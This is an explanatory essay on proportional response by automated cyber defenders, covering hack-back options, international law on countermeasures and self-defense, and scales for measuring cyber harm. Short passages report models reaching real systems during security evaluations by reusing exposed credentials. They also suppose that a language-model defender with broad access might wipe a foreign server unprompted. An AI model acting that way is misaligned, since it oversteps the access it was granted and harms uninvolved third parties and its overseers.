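# Proportional response by automated cyber defense when the two sides count harm differently

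## What automated cyber defense does and where proportionality comes in

Automated cyber defense is the use of software to detect an attack on a computer network and respond without a person approving that particular action, though a person may have written the rule or set the goal months earlier. Responses range from dropping a connection to breaking into the attacker's machine. Specialists call responses beyond passive protection "active defense", but they disagree about what the term covers. *Into the Gray Zone*, a 2016 George Washington University report, distinguishes it from hacking back, while in loose usage the two often mean the same thing. The broad sense, which includes hacking back, is more useful for comparing responses because it puts disconnecting one's own laptop and wiping a stranger's server on the same scale.

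Proportionality requires that a response not be excessive relative to the injury, the defensive aim or the military advantage, depending on the body of law. *Active Cyber Defense* (Denning and Strawser, 2017) gives the example of a foreign plane that spies on a country in peacetime. The country may escort the plane to an airfield, but shooting it down would be wrong. That comparison is easy because nearly everyone ranks a crew's lives above a few photographs. Digital damage is harder to rank, and whoever builds an automated defender has to do much of the ranking in advance.

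### How an intrusion unfolds, and why seconds matter

The damage in an intrusion usually comes last. *Into the Gray Zone* describes an attacker who first scouts targets, builds malicious software (malware) and picks a victim. The attacker then delivers the malware, which exploits a flaw and installs a tool for getting back in. The attacker sets up a command-and-control channel to send orders to the infected machine, then gains wider permissions, explores the network, moves from machine to machine, and finally steals files or shuts something down.

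If a defender acts while the attacker controls only one machine, only that machine needs cleaning. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) therefore tracks "breakout time", the time between an attacker's first access and first move to another system. Among the criminal intrusions it observed in 2025, the average breakout time was 29 minutes and the shortest was 27 seconds. CrowdStrike reported that average speed had increased by 65% from 2024.

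AI is likely to shorten these times further. In July 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, warned that attackers using AI can already scout targets and search for flaws in minutes, work that used to take weeks (The Record, *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*). By November, the NCSC had seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The new tools are fast, exhaustive and cheap, but they are also noisy, which makes them easy to detect for now.

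Twenty-seven seconds is too short for an analyst to open an alert and understand it, so only an automatic system can cut off the first infected machine in time. Speed is a much weaker reason to automate breaking into a server abroad. Denning and Strawser point out that a victim can stop an attack by blocking packets, removing malware and fixing vulnerabilities, and that the main benefit of hacking back is identifying the attackers, perhaps to prosecute or neutralize them later. That work can usually wait for a person. The hard exception would be a flood of traffic too large for the victim to block at the edge of its own network, but even then victims commonly ask upstream internet providers to drop the packets.

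### A port, a server and six kinds of response

In an invented case, an intrusion stops a state-run port in country A for eight hours. The trail leads to a server in country B that also hosts a broadcaster and 400 small firms. The port's automated defender can block the server, enter it to delete the attacker's tools, or wipe it.

The broadcaster and the firms are third parties, meaning people or organizations that a response harms but that did not carry out the attack. The defender cannot tell from the trail whether the attacker rented space on the server or hijacked it, and Denning and Strawser note that most attacks run through compromised machines. Attribution, or establishing who is responsible, means identifying a machine, a person and perhaps a state, each on different evidence, and the defender at the port has identified only the machine.

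Responses differ most in where they take effect. Counter-intrusion is entering or altering a system outside the defender's own network in response to an attack. When a private party does this, it is commonly called hack-back. The table lists responses from mildest to harshest.

| Response | At the port | Where it takes effect | Counter-intrusion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking | Refuse traffic from the server in B | The port's network | No |
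| Isolating | Disconnect the port's infected computers | The port's network | No |
| Deceiving or tracking | Give the intruder a fake cargo database, or a file that reports where it ends up | The port's network for the fake database, the intruder's machine for the reporting file | Only if the file acts on the intruder's machine |
| Redirecting traffic | Divert the malware's calls for orders to a machine the defender runs | The port's network, or the internet addresses the malware uses | Depends on what the defender sends back |
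| Disabling tools | Enter the server in B and delete the attacker's programs | Country B | Yes |
| Damaging systems | Wipe the server in B | Country B | Yes |

Blocking and isolating are mostly harmless to outsiders, but refusing all traffic from the server would cut the port off from any of the 400 firms that ship through it. Denning and Strawser suggest that when an address carries both legitimate and hostile traffic, it may be better to block only the hostile part or work with the owner.

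Deceptive defenses start inside the defender's own network. A honeypot is a decoy machine that lures intruders in so that the defender can watch them. A beacon is code hidden in a sensitive file. A simple beacon raises an alarm when someone tries to take the file out of the network, and an aggressive one sends back details of the computers the stolen file passes through. Georgia's government went further against a Russia-based hacker who had infected 300 to 400 computers in key agencies. It deliberately let him infect one more, which held spyware in an archive titled "Georgian-NATO Agreement". He downloaded the archive, and the spyware photographed him through his webcam and searched his documents. Denning and Strawser class this as a counterstrike, but one in which the target was complicit because he stole the archive containing the spyware.

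Redirection is the awkward middle case. In 1999 the hosting company Conxion, which ran the World Trade Organization's servers, answered a flood of junk traffic by sending it back to its source, which was flooded in turn. The US action in April 2011 against Coreflood, a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) with more than two million members, was gentler. Under a court order, a nonprofit group working with the FBI replaced the botnet's command servers with its own, which sent each infected machine a command to stop running the malware. Denning and Strawser do not count this as hacking back. By the definition above it is borderline, because the operators changed what other people's computers were doing without the owners' permission. The government also left the malware in place, partly because removing it might have damaged the machines. That risk matters for the port, where "delete the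 attacker's tools" sounds like the careful option.

Entering someone else's system can cause harm even when none is intended. An attempt to install surveillance code in a core router may have cut Syria off from the internet in 2012. The benefits can also be small. *Into the Gray Zone* advises against missions to recover stolen data, since a competent thief will already have copied it elsewhere.

Damaging the attacker's own systems is the harshest response, and Denning and Strawser treat retaliation for a past attack as offense. Wiping the server in B may not count as damaging the attacker. If he hijacked it, he loses a disposable foothold, and the server's owner and the 401 legitimate customers bear the rest of the harm.

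### Scripted, learned and language-model defenders

A scripted defender follows rules that people wrote beforehand. For example, it may lock an account after three wrong passwords. An intrusion prevention system compares traffic with known hostile patterns and updates the firewall's block list when it finds a match. Scripts can also escalate their responses in steps. In 2004 the company Symbiot sold a product whose responses escalated from challenges through honeypots, quarantine and reflected traffic to blacklisting upstream providers. The company also published rules of engagement that discussed necessity and proportionality.

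A learned defender learns from data what normal activity looks like and reacts to departures from it. The US military research agency DARPA sponsored a program to recognize users continuously by the way they type, move the mouse and compose documents, so that a system could end a session when the pattern stopped matching. Nobody writes a rule describing an impostor, but a person still chooses how large a mismatch ends the session. Depending on that choice, the system may cut off an employee who is typing differently because of a sprained wrist.

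A language-model defender is an agent built around a model that plans, calls software tools, observes the results and adjusts. Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Agentic Security*, reviewed 274 papers on such systems and sorted agents by the authority they hold:

- Level 0 agents only recommend.
- Level 1 agents assist a human operator.
- Level 2 agents carry out parts of a job and need approval at critical points.
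- Level 3 agents plan and act from start to finish with little or no human involvement.

The same model can power a Level 1 assistant and a Level 3 agent. A system counts as an automated defender only at Level 3 and in the parts of Level 2 that run without human approval. Shahriar and colleagues found that defensive agents have less autonomy than offensive ones because they often need human approval.

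These designs differ in when harm is weighed. With a script, people weigh it when they write the rule, and an inspector can read the rule before anything happens. With a learned system, much of the weighing lies in the data and the threshold. A language model can produce a new justification on the spot for a situation its builders never described. A scripted defender at the port wipes the server only if someone wrote a rule allowing it, but a language-model defender with a broad goal and enough access might wipe it unprompted. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) gives some support to that worry. It reports that in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials.

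### What runs in 2026 and what exists on paper

Automated blocking is already common. Firewalls, anti-malware tools and intrusion prevention systems constantly act on their own, as do account lockouts. But Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) that defenders cannot use AI as attackers do. An attacker's software gets a clear signal when an exploit works. A defender's often gets none, and it acts on the live systems it is supposed to protect, where a bad firewall rule can cause the damage an attacker wants. In Martin's account of the post, Chismon concludes that agentic defense is not ready to be relied on, and the NCSC offers five questions for judging the risk of automating a task, covering its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. By those criteria, disconnecting one laptop is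 a low-risk task to automate, while wiping a shared server abroad is a very high-risk one.

The NCSC is planning the most ambitious public scheme for automated cyber defense. Its Cyber Shield would pair "red" agents that probe networks for weaknesses with "blue" agents that defend them in real time, and Computer Weekly reported that the agents would not necessarily need human intervention. Automated scanning of British networks already exists in some form. The Record noted that fully autonomous repair does not, and that the agency gave no timeline. The agents would work on critical infrastructure under the control of the organizations that own it, so the published plan is for defense at home, not counter-intrusion.

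People have been in charge of the publicly described operations against attackers' infrastructure. The operation against the Coreflood botnet needed a judge's approval. In Operation Cronos, Britain's National Crime Agency disrupted the ransomware gang LockBit's systems and tried to destroy trust among its members. RUSI, a defense think tank, judges that the gang never effectively recovered. In the port case, such operations would need cooperation from other countries, which may be hard to get. Carnegie Endowment (2024) warned that cooperation between police forces is typically impossible with adversaries and cumbersome even with allies, and that a host country's consent is far from guaranteed.

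Technical ability is no longer much of a barrier to automated intrusion. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps of a simulated network intrusion, though it struggled against a hardened and actively defended network. Defenders can use this kind of software to break into networks, just as attackers can.

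The best-known account of an automated system that strikes back is thinly documented. In August 2014, *Wired* published an interview in which Edward Snowden, the former contractor who had leaked secrets of the US National Security Agency (NSA), described a program called MonsterMind. According to the passage reproduced in *New Snowden Interview in Wired* (Schneier, 2014), the software would look for traffic patterns that suggested a foreign attack, block the attack from entering the country, and then "automatically fire back, with no human involvement". *Meet MonsterMind, the NSA Bot That Could Wage Cyberwar Autonomously* (Zetter, 2014) makes the weaker claim that the program could one day be designed to return fire. Snowden did not specify whether a counterstrike would disable the attacking machine or only the hostile tools on it, which is roughly the choice between wiping the server in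 B and cleaning it.

Snowden's own objection was that attacks can be misattributed. Someone in China could make an attack look Russian, he told the magazine, and the United States would end up "shooting back at a Russian hospital". The cryptographer Matt Blaze thought any builder would know about this problem, since nearly all attacks pass through innocent users' machines, but he found hacking back just as troubling. Snowden said MonsterMind was in the works when he left his NSA job in 2013. Zetter wrote that it was unclear whether the program existed, and the agency declined to comment on specifics, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *NSA planned automated cyberwarfare program*. All of this rests on Snowden's account, now twelve years old, which is decent evidence that somebody at the NSA considered the idea, though not that anyone built it.

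### Where proportionality comes in

Denning and Strawser argue that a state may act against a cyber threat if the unjust harm it prevents exceeds, and is proportionate to, the harm it foresees for innocent people. The test assumes that someone can compare the two harms, but in the port case the operators in A and the government in B would value each of these events differently. The operators see eight hours of idle ships at a state facility, and perhaps a rehearsal for something worse, while B's government sees a brief disruption at a foreign port. The operators might regard deleting the attacker's tools as a courtesy to B, since it cleans an infected machine, while B might regard the entry itself as the offense, however little the defender changed. To A, the wiped server is one machine on a list of hostile addresses, but wiping it takes a broadcaster in B off the air and leaves 400 businesses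 in difficulty, and B may well suspect that silencing the broadcaster was the goal. The two counts can differ this much even if both sides are honest. An automated defender built in A would apply A's values when it responds, and officials in B would see the wiped server but not the reasoning behind it.

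## What proportionality requires in law

In international law, "proportionality" refers to three separate requirements, and there is no general rule that a response must match the attack. If country A answers an unlawful act without using force, its response must be commensurate with the injury it suffered. If A uses force against an armed attack, it may use only the force needed to stop that attack. If A and country B are already at war, A's commanders must not launch an attack whose expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage they expect.

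Some of these comparisons hold up better than others when the two sides disagree about harm. This depends on whether a comparison requires a shared scale of harm, meaning a measure of damage that both sides accept and on which they would give an event roughly the same value.

| | Countermeasures | Self-defense | Attacks in armed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Another state's unlawful act | An armed attack | An attack during a war |
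| Main comparison | The response against the injury | The force used against the force needed to stop the attack | Civilian harm against military advantage |
| Who estimates what | The injured state: its own injury, the gravity of the breach and the rights on both sides | The defending state: the force it needs, and the total harm to civilians and other states | Planners and commanders: the harm and the advantage they expect beforehand |
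| Main source | Article 51 of the articles on state responsibility | Customary law, alongside article 51 of the UN Charter | Article 51(5)(b) of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions |
| Tallinn Manual 2.0 | Rules 20 to 25, chiefly 23 | Rules 71 and 72 | Rule 113 |

### Where the rules come from

All three happen to lead to an article 51. The International Law Commission, a UN body of 34 experts, finished the articles on state responsibility in 2001. They are not a treaty, but the United Nations' *Article 51. Proportionality*, which reprints the article with its commentary and later case law, records that the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body treated the article in 2002 as a statement of customary law. Customary law arises from what states generally do and accept as law. Brazil has questioned whether the rules on countermeasures are customary law at all.

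The UN Charter recognizes a right of self-defense without mentioning proportionality. That requirement comes from customary law and from the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states. The proportionality rule for armed conflict is in a 1977 treaty, but Biggio and Kastelic (2026), in *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations*, note that it also binds states outside the treaty as customary law.

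No treaty specifically governs cyber operations. The nearest thing to a handbook is the Tallinn Manual 2.0 of 2017, in which nineteen international lawyers restated existing law as numbered rules with commentary. The work grew partly out of the 2007 cyber incident in Estonia (Jensen 2018, *The Tallinn Manual 2.0*). The Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE), a NATO-accredited center in Tallinn, hosted the project. Legal advisers use the book regularly, but it represents only its authors' views, not those of NATO or any state (CCDCOE, *Tallinn Manual*).

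The third edition of the Tallinn Manual is overdue or nearly overdue. The CCDCOE launched Tallinn Manual 3.0 in 2021 as a five-year revision that would draw on state practice and official statements. Just Security's undated author page for Marko Milanovic lists him as co-general editor of the project, which was then still under way, and lawyers writing in 2026 were still citing the 2017 rules.

Official statements, where they exist, have become the better guide. Biggio and Kastelic counted 36 national positions on international law in cyberspace at the end of 2025, plus common positions from the African Union and the European Union. Khotcholava (2026), in *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices*, put the number of national positions at 37 by October 2026. Most governments have published no national position, and NATO members are over-represented among those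 that have. ComplexDiscovery, summarizing a survey, attributed 17 of the positions to them in early 2026.

### Countermeasures: weighing the response against the injury

A countermeasure is a normally unlawful act that a state may take, without force, to make another state stop its own unlawful act or repair the damage. Suspending trade rights is a traditional example. Dias (2024), in *Countermeasures in international law and their role in cyberspace*, gives a digital example from the 2022 ransomware attacks that crippled Costa Rica's customs, payroll and health systems. If a state was responsible for the attacks, Costa Rica could have tried to disable the computers that launched the malware.

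Four articles set the conditions:

- Article 49 limits the purpose to bringing the other state back into compliance, which rules out punishment. The injured state should also act, as far as possible, in a way that lets it resume its own obligations later.
- Article 50 puts some obligations out of reach, including the ban on force, fundamental human rights and the protection of diplomats.
- Article 51 requires a countermeasure to be "commensurate with the injury suffered", taking into account the gravity of the unlawful act and "the rights in question".
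- Article 52 requires the injured state to call on the other to comply, to notify it of the countermeasure and to offer negotiations. It may skip the notice and the offer when it has to act urgently to preserve its rights.

The Tallinn experts applied the law of countermeasures to cyberspace with few changes. Their rule 20 entitles states to take countermeasures, rule 21 defines the purpose, and rule 22 lists the obligations that countermeasures may not affect. Rule 24 reserves countermeasures for the injured state, and rule 25 forbids any that would violate an obligation owed to a third state. Rule 23 repeats the proportionality requirement. Its commentary adds that the response need not be of the same kind, so a state may answer a hack with a trade measure, or a trade measure with a hack. The experts also urged considerable care, because connected systems make the consequences of a cyber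 countermeasure hard to predict.

"Injury" here means more than repair bills. It includes harm to a state's legal rights, and two cases show how much difference that makes.

The Air Services arbitration of 1978 arose after France refused to let Pan Am change to a plane of a different size in London on flights from the US west coast. The United States responded with an order suspending all Air France flights to Los Angeles. The tribunal accepted the American measure even though it was the more costly of the two. The arbitrators wrote that proportionality "can at best be accomplished by approximation", and that they had to weigh the principle at stake as well as the airlines' losses. They judged the importance of that principle by its place in American air transport policy and in the many agreements the United States had signed with other countries. On that basis, they found that the measure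 was not "clearly disproportionate". One arbitrator, Paul Reuter, agreed with the legal analysis but had serious doubts about the result.

The case is an odd basis for a measure of proportionality. Airlines' losses come in money, which is about as close to a shared scale as two governments get, yet the tribunal decided that money alone was not enough. It also considered the importance of the principle to the injured state, as that state itself valued it. Country A could use the same reasoning to argue that an intrusion into a state port matters far more than eight hours of idle ships. Country B could then argue that a foreign program's entry into a server on its soil matters far more than a few deleted files.

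Under the ICJ's 1997 judgment in Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros, an injured state has to consider what its response takes from the other side as well as its own loss. Hungary had abandoned a dam project on the Danube that it had agreed by treaty to build with Czechoslovakia. Czechoslovakia responded by diverting the river on its own territory, taking between 80 and 90 percent of the water for its own use before returning it to the main bed. The court held that Hungary had broken the treaty, but that the diversion was disproportionate because it deprived Hungary of an equitable and reasonable share of a shared resource. The official commentary adds that the position of other affected states may count too.

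As worded, the injury test needs a shared scale, since a response can hardly be commensurate with an injury unless somebody can measure both. A 1928 award had condemned only reprisals "out of all proportion" to the original act, and a 1996 draft of the article kept that negative form. The Commission then adopted the stricter positive wording because a negative test might leave too much latitude.

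In both cases the parties had no shared scale, but they had agreed to accept a third party's rough valuation. Trade law relies on third parties the most. WTO members may retaliate only with the organization's authorization, and arbitrators set the amount when the parties dispute it. A state responding to a cyber operation usually has no such third party. It makes its own estimate first and bears the burden of proof if anyone reviews it, according to the Cyber Law Toolkit's *Countermeasures*, an online reference that collects state positions. Delerue, in *States' Discourse on Third-Party and Collective Countermeasures in Cyberspace*, points out that no state has publicly justified a cyber operation as a countermeasure, so nobody really knows how a court would judge a stalled port.

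### Self-defense: how much force will stop the attack

Force is lawful in self-defense only against an armed attack. Under rule 71 of the manual, a cyber operation can be an armed attack if its scale and effects are grave enough. Judging their gravity is itself a measurement problem. Rule 72 requires the defensive force to be necessary and proportionate. O'Meara's *Exploring the Necessity and Proportionality of Self-Defense in the Cyber Context* (2025) gives the fullest recent account of both requirements.

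Force must first be necessary, which means it has to be the last resort. If firewalls, patches or a milder cyber operation can reliably stop the attack, a forcible reply is unlawful, however bad the attack was. The defender must also aim at the author of the attack, so it has to know who that is. O'Meara adds in a note that this creates difficulties for any automated defense that is more than passive. Those difficulties are serious, because tracing an attack to an address does not identify its author.

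Proportionality limits a state to the force it needs to halt or repel the attack. The response need not be in kind, so a state may answer a digital attack with conventional weapons, and may have to if the attacker owns few computers worth disabling. A small attack that is hard to stop could therefore justify more force than a destructive one that is already over.

Judging whether a measure will end an attack depends much less on a shared scale of harm, because it is a question of fact. The two sides might disagree completely about what a stalled port is worth and still agree that blocking one address ended the attack. Defenders can get this judgment wrong, and often they do not yet know how large the attack is. O'Meara advises limiting the first response until the full threat is clear.

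The second part of the test requires that the defensive operation as a whole not do excessive harm to civilians, other states or the wider international community. Applying it means putting a value on damage to people who did not attack, and on networks that damage is hard even to list. Military traffic shares cables, satellites and routers with civilian traffic, and a self-copying program can spread far beyond its target. O'Meara concludes that a state that cannot quantify the possible harm, especially to civilians, may be unable to comply, in which case the law prohibits that particular tool.

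The ICJ's 2003 Oil Platforms judgment complicates this a little. In April 1988, during the Iran–Iraq war, a mine badly damaged the American frigate Samuel B. Roberts in the Gulf. US forces responded with a large operation, destroying two Iranian oil platform complexes and attacking Iranian warships. The court was not satisfied that Iran had laid the mine, or that hitting the platforms was necessary; it noted that the United States had never complained to Iran about military activity on them. It also found that neither the whole operation nor the destruction of the platforms was a proportionate response to an unidentified party's mining of one warship, which did not sink and on which nobody died.

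The court compared the American response with the damage to one ship, which looks a lot like the injury test. If proportionality only concerned what would stop the attack, the court should have asked how much force would prevent more mining. The gap between the response and the damage was so wide that almost any measure would have shown it, so the judgment does not prove that self-defense requires an even match. It does suggest that a state that uses effective but enormous force should expect judges to consider the harm it originally suffered. O'Meara similarly writes that the victim state first assesses proportionality from its own perspective, but courts or other states later judge that assessment objectively.

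### Armed conflict: civilian harm against military advantage

Once a war has begun, each attack must satisfy another rule besides the limits on self-defense. Rule 113 of the manual closely follows Additional Protocol I. It prohibits a cyber attack if the attacker should expect incidental civilian deaths, injuries or damage to civilian objects that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Commanders have to estimate both the harm and the advantage beforehand, using what they know at the time.

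The proportionality test does not consider how badly the enemy has already hurt the attacker's side. A commander whose country has lost a whole power grid is allowed no more civilian harm than one whose country has lost nothing. The two sides therefore do not need to agree on how to value past attacks, and the attacker estimates both the civilian harm and the military advantage. No one has ever produced a rate for converting one into the other, but the word "excessive" only requires a judgment that the harm clearly outweighs the advantage.

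States disagree about which cyber operations the proportionality rule covers. The rule applies only to "attacks", which Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions defines as acts of violence, and a program that shuts down a server without physically damaging it is not obviously violent. Biggio and Kastelic found 24 states that mention the notion of attack in their positions. Six lean towards requiring physical harm, twelve would include at least some operations that only stop a system working, and six leave the matter open.

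Positions also vary within each camp. Israel would count a loss of function only if physical damage caused it or is expected to follow from it, for example when shutting down an airfield's power is likely to make an aircraft crash. France requires only that the equipment no longer provide its service, even temporarily. Costa Rica thinks that encrypting data with ransomware could qualify. The Tallinn experts also disagreed. Rain Liivoja, who reviews the argument in the Lieber Institute's *CyCon 2026 Series* (2026), explains that all of them accepted physical harm as the test in rule 92, and most would add damage that requires replacing components. Only a minority would include any disabling of the system. Ukraine has recently taken a position close to that of the majority.

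A second gap concerns data. If data is not an "object" in law, then deleting a hospital's records or a company's accounts does not by itself count as damage to a civilian object. By Biggio and Kastelic's count, only eleven states have addressed this question. Seven treat data as an object, two do not, and two want more study. Even the two that do not accept that an operation against data can be an attack if harm to people or physical things is foreseeable.

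Jeff Biller, in the Lieber Institute's *Year Ahead 2026* (2026), doubts that governments will settle any of this soon. He thinks they value operations that degrade an enemy's society without causing physical damage, and that clearer rules would restrict such operations. That seems plausible, though he infers it from governments' silence.

### What states still dispute

A countermeasure needs a prior unlawful act, so it matters a great deal whether merely entering a foreign computer is unlawful. Delerue notes that several states, like the Tallinn experts, find a violation of sovereignty only when the harm passes some threshold or the target is of a special kind. Britain does not accept that sovereignty supplies a specific rule against cyber intrusions. Under the African Union's 2024 common position, unauthorized access by a state is unlawful however little harm it causes.

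This dispute affects both a defender's right to respond and its need to justify the response. On the African Union's view, A may respond to an intrusion that broke nothing, but its own harmless entry into B is also a breach that A must justify. On the British view, the entry may need no justification, and the original intrusion may give A no right to respond. A problem arises if A follows the British view and B follows the African Union's. A would enter B's server believing it had nothing to justify, while B would regard the entry as unlawful and might consider countermeasures of its own.

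Some states have addressed part of the disagreement over harm. Denmark says that a state need not suffer actual harm before taking countermeasures, which covers attacks that its defenses stopped partway. The Czech Republic says that a lack of physical damage does not rule out countermeasures.

Giving an intruder prior notice of a countermeasure lets him move and may reveal how the defender found him. Austria, the Czech Republic and Denmark accept a duty to notify, but all three allow for cases in which a state cannot or need not do so first. Costa Rica would drop the procedural steps, including the call to stop, whenever they would defeat the purpose of the countermeasure. Canada wants state practice to settle the details. Dias argues that cyberspace needs no special rule, because the existing exception for urgency already allows rapid and covert responses. Her reading fits the text better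 than the claim that the old rules have broken down. But if every cyber response counts as urgent, the duty to notify will never apply, and the other side will lose the one step that would let it explain that it was not responsible.

The Czech position is that countermeasures must be reversible as far as possible. Denmark agrees but acknowledges that the precise meaning of this in cyberspace is unclear. Article 49 is about letting the injured state resume its obligations. A defender that has left B's server has in one sense resumed them, though the data it deleted may be gone for good. In the Danube case, the ICJ linked reversibility to the aim of inducing compliance but did not rule on the point because it had already found the diversion disproportionate. For an engineer, suspending a process or making an encrypted backup before deletion is easier to justify than a wipe.

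Most cyber operations fall well below the threshold of an armed attack. Under the "accumulation of events" theory, a state may treat connected attacks from the same source as one attack. O'Meara reports general support for the theory among scholars and some sign of it in recent practice, including the EU's 2024 declaration, but he does not consider it established law. In Oil Platforms, the ICJ considered a series of incidents "taken cumulatively" and found that they still fell short of an armed attack, which suggests that adding up smaller attacks could matter.

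Repeated intrusions make proportionality harder to judge. A state that has absorbed fifty intrusions without responding and then answers the fifty-first will think its response modest. The other side may see a violent reaction to one minor incident, especially if it never knew about the other fifty or does not accept that they should be counted together.

**Help from third states.** In 2019 Estonia's president argued that uninjured states should be able to take countermeasures on a victim's behalf. Delerue counts ten other governments that have since taken a view. Six of the eleven clearly support some version of the idea (Austria, Colombia, Costa Rica, Estonia, Ireland and Poland). France rejects it, and Canada sees too little state practice to call it law. Supporters argue that small states may lack the skills to respond, and that the UN Charter already allows allies to join in self-defense.

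The ICJ's 1986 Nicaragua judgment goes against them. It held that only the victims of the acts alleged against Nicaragua could be justified in taking proportionate countermeasures, not the United States. The precedent is weaker than it looks because the American response involved force and the victims had not asked for it. Dias concludes that present law does not let an uninjured state act just to support a victim, though such a state may help the victim take its own countermeasures. She sees growing support for letting uninjured states act when the breached obligation is owed to all states, but not enough evidence that this right exists.

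If three allies each respond in proportion to the same injury, the responsible state suffers three times the harm it inflicted. Austria supports countermeasures by other states when the breach concerns the whole international community, but warns that proportionality would limit them significantly.

### The port under each test

These proportionality requirements do not apply to the mild responses. When the port blocks traffic from the server in B or unplugs its own infected machines, it normally breaches no obligation that A owes to B. At worst the block is retorsion, an unfriendly but lawful act. The requirements therefore do not protect the firms in B whose shipments get stuck, although a prudent operator would still want to spare them.

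Legal questions start when the defender deletes the attacker's tools, at least if entry alone is a breach. Deletion can be justified as a countermeasure only if a state is responsible for the attack, and the port's defender has identified only a machine. Canada's standard for attribution is reasonable grounds, while international courts tend to look for clear and convincing evidence. If A gets the attribution wrong, its response is itself a wrongful act.

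If criminals ran the intrusion and B's government had no part in it, B could still be in breach of its duty not to knowingly let its territory be used against other states, a duty that goes back to the ICJ's Corfu Channel judgment of 1949. But twenty-seven seconds into an intrusion, B almost certainly does not know about it, so A cannot rely on B's failure to act until somebody has told B and given it a chance to respond. Asking B for consent may be quicker, and consent would make A's entry lawful without any weighing of harm.

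Now suppose A can prove B's intelligence service was responsible. Deleting the tools while the intrusion continues looks proportionate under almost any reading of article 51, since it removes only B's means of committing the unlawful act. Wiping the server is much harder to defend. A could cite Air Services to argue that the principle of leaving ports alone outweighs some lost commerce. But the broadcaster and the 400 firms had no part in the intrusion, and silencing a broadcaster comes close to infringing the human rights that article 50 protects.

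A also had a less harmful way to achieve the same aim. In 2007 an arbitral tribunal rejected Mexico's defense of a tax as a countermeasure against the United States, because Mexico could have sought American compliance without impairing the protections owed to foreign investors. The same reasoning would count against the wipe. If the intrusion is already over, A also has to show that it is seeking reparation, because a wipe done only to retaliate is punishment.

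The right of self-defense probably does not arise, because an eight-hour stoppage with no deaths or physical damage is unlikely to be an armed attack, although O'Meara stresses that no bright line exists. If it were an armed attack, the first question would be whether blocking the server had stopped it. If it had, A did not need to use force, and the size of the wipe would not matter.

In a war between A and B, the result could depend on A's published position on what counts as an attack. The server might be a lawful target if B's forces use it and disabling it offers a definite military advantage. Under the narrow reading of "attack", a wipe that leaves the hardware intact may fall outside rule 113, so A would not have to weigh the harm to the broadcaster and the firms. A would still have to confirm that the server was a military target and take constant care to spare civilians. Under France's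 reading, the wipe is an attack, so A must weigh the loss of the broadcaster and the firms' services before launching it. If data is an object, A must also weigh the loss of the customers' files.

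## How cyber harm is measured and why the measures disagree

The law requires states to weigh one harm against another but provides no scale for comparing them. Insurers, emergency responders and lawyers have built scales for their own work, but nobody designed one to compare an attack with the response to it. According to *Cybersecurity Monitoring Centre*, an SCL commentary for technology lawyers, cyber incidents have no universal measure of impact, unlike physical disasters.

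### Money, organizations and hours

Britain has come closest to a public measure of cyber harm. In February 2025 the Cyber Monitoring Centre (CMC), a nonprofit set up by the insurance industry, launched a scale that rates major incidents from 1 to 5, as meteorologists rate hurricanes. Its founders wanted to solve a problem that arose in 2022, when Lloyd's of London told insurers to exclude "cyber war" from their policies without settling who would decide whether an attack was an act of war. According to Computer Weekly's *Cyber Monitoring Centre develops hurricane scale to count cost of cyber attacks*, the founders came to think the size of an event mattered more than which country was behind it.

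The UK Cyber Monitoring Centre (CMC) rates an incident by how many organizations lost £1,000 or more in their UK operations and how much they lost in total. A Category 5 incident involves more than 136,000 such organizations and more than £5 billion in losses, according to IT Brew's *UK's CMC to rank cyber incident severity* (2025). The total covers lost business, data restoration, incident response, extortion payments, transferred funds and knock-on losses. Infosecurity Magazine's *New UK Cyber Monitoring Centre Introduces 'Richter Scale' for Cyber-Attacks* lists legal liability, fines, apology payments and effects on individuals among the omissions. The CMC leaves these out because the figures arrive late and a fine often only moves a cost from one party to another.

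The CMC completed two assessments in 2025, according to RUSI's *Cyber Monitoring Centre*. It put that spring's attacks on the retailers M&S and Co-op in Category 2, with an estimated cost of £270 million to £440 million. ITPro's *Financial impact of cyber attacks on UK retailers laid bare* notes that the CMC left out Harrods, another victim, for lack of information. The CMC put the August attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover in Category 3. Computer Weekly's *Jaguar Land Rover attack to cost UK £1.9bn, say cyber monitors* reports that it cost about £1.9 billion and harmed more than 5,000 other organizations. Wells (2025) gives the modeled range as £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion, a £500 million spread that exceeds the highest estimate for the retail attacks.

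The CMC's earlier trial run shows how much a money scale can miss. In 2023 criminals attacked the file-transfer service MoveIT, hitting more than 2,000 organizations and exposing the personal data of about 64 million people. The CMC judged the economic effect on Britain close to negligible. It put the 2024 ransomware attack on Synnovis, a laboratory that processes blood tests for London hospitals, in Category 2. BBC's *Ransomware attack contributed to patient's death* reported that the attack disrupted more than 10,000 appointments and that a long wait for a blood test result contributed to one patient's death. The CMC's total can include the cost of catching up on delayed treatment, but it does not count the death. The CMC rated CrowdStrike's faulty software update of July 2024 higher than both, at Category 3, although it was not an attack.

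Ciaran Martin, who founded the NCSC and chairs the CMC's technical committee, said at the launch that he would still call Synnovis one of the most impactful recent attacks on Britain, because it affected people "beyond its mere financial impact". He also thinks the law gives too much weight to data, and says most people would rather lose their data than their medical care. When the Conti gang disrupted Irish healthcare for months in 2021, the health service had to notify regulators only after the gang published some medical records. The halt to cancer surgery had not triggered any such obligation.

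New Zealand's government ranks cyber harm differently. Its second-highest category covers incidents that affect key sensitive data or disrupt essential services at organizations of national significance. The New Zealand NCSC's *Quarter One Cyber Security Insights* counted three such incidents in early 2026, all involving access to sensitive data, which affected thousands of people. The agency reports financial losses separately. Its *Quarter Four Cyber Security Insights 2025* recorded 1,131 incidents that quarter, but only 308 reports gave an amount lost, so the total of $3.2 million excludes any losses from the other 823.

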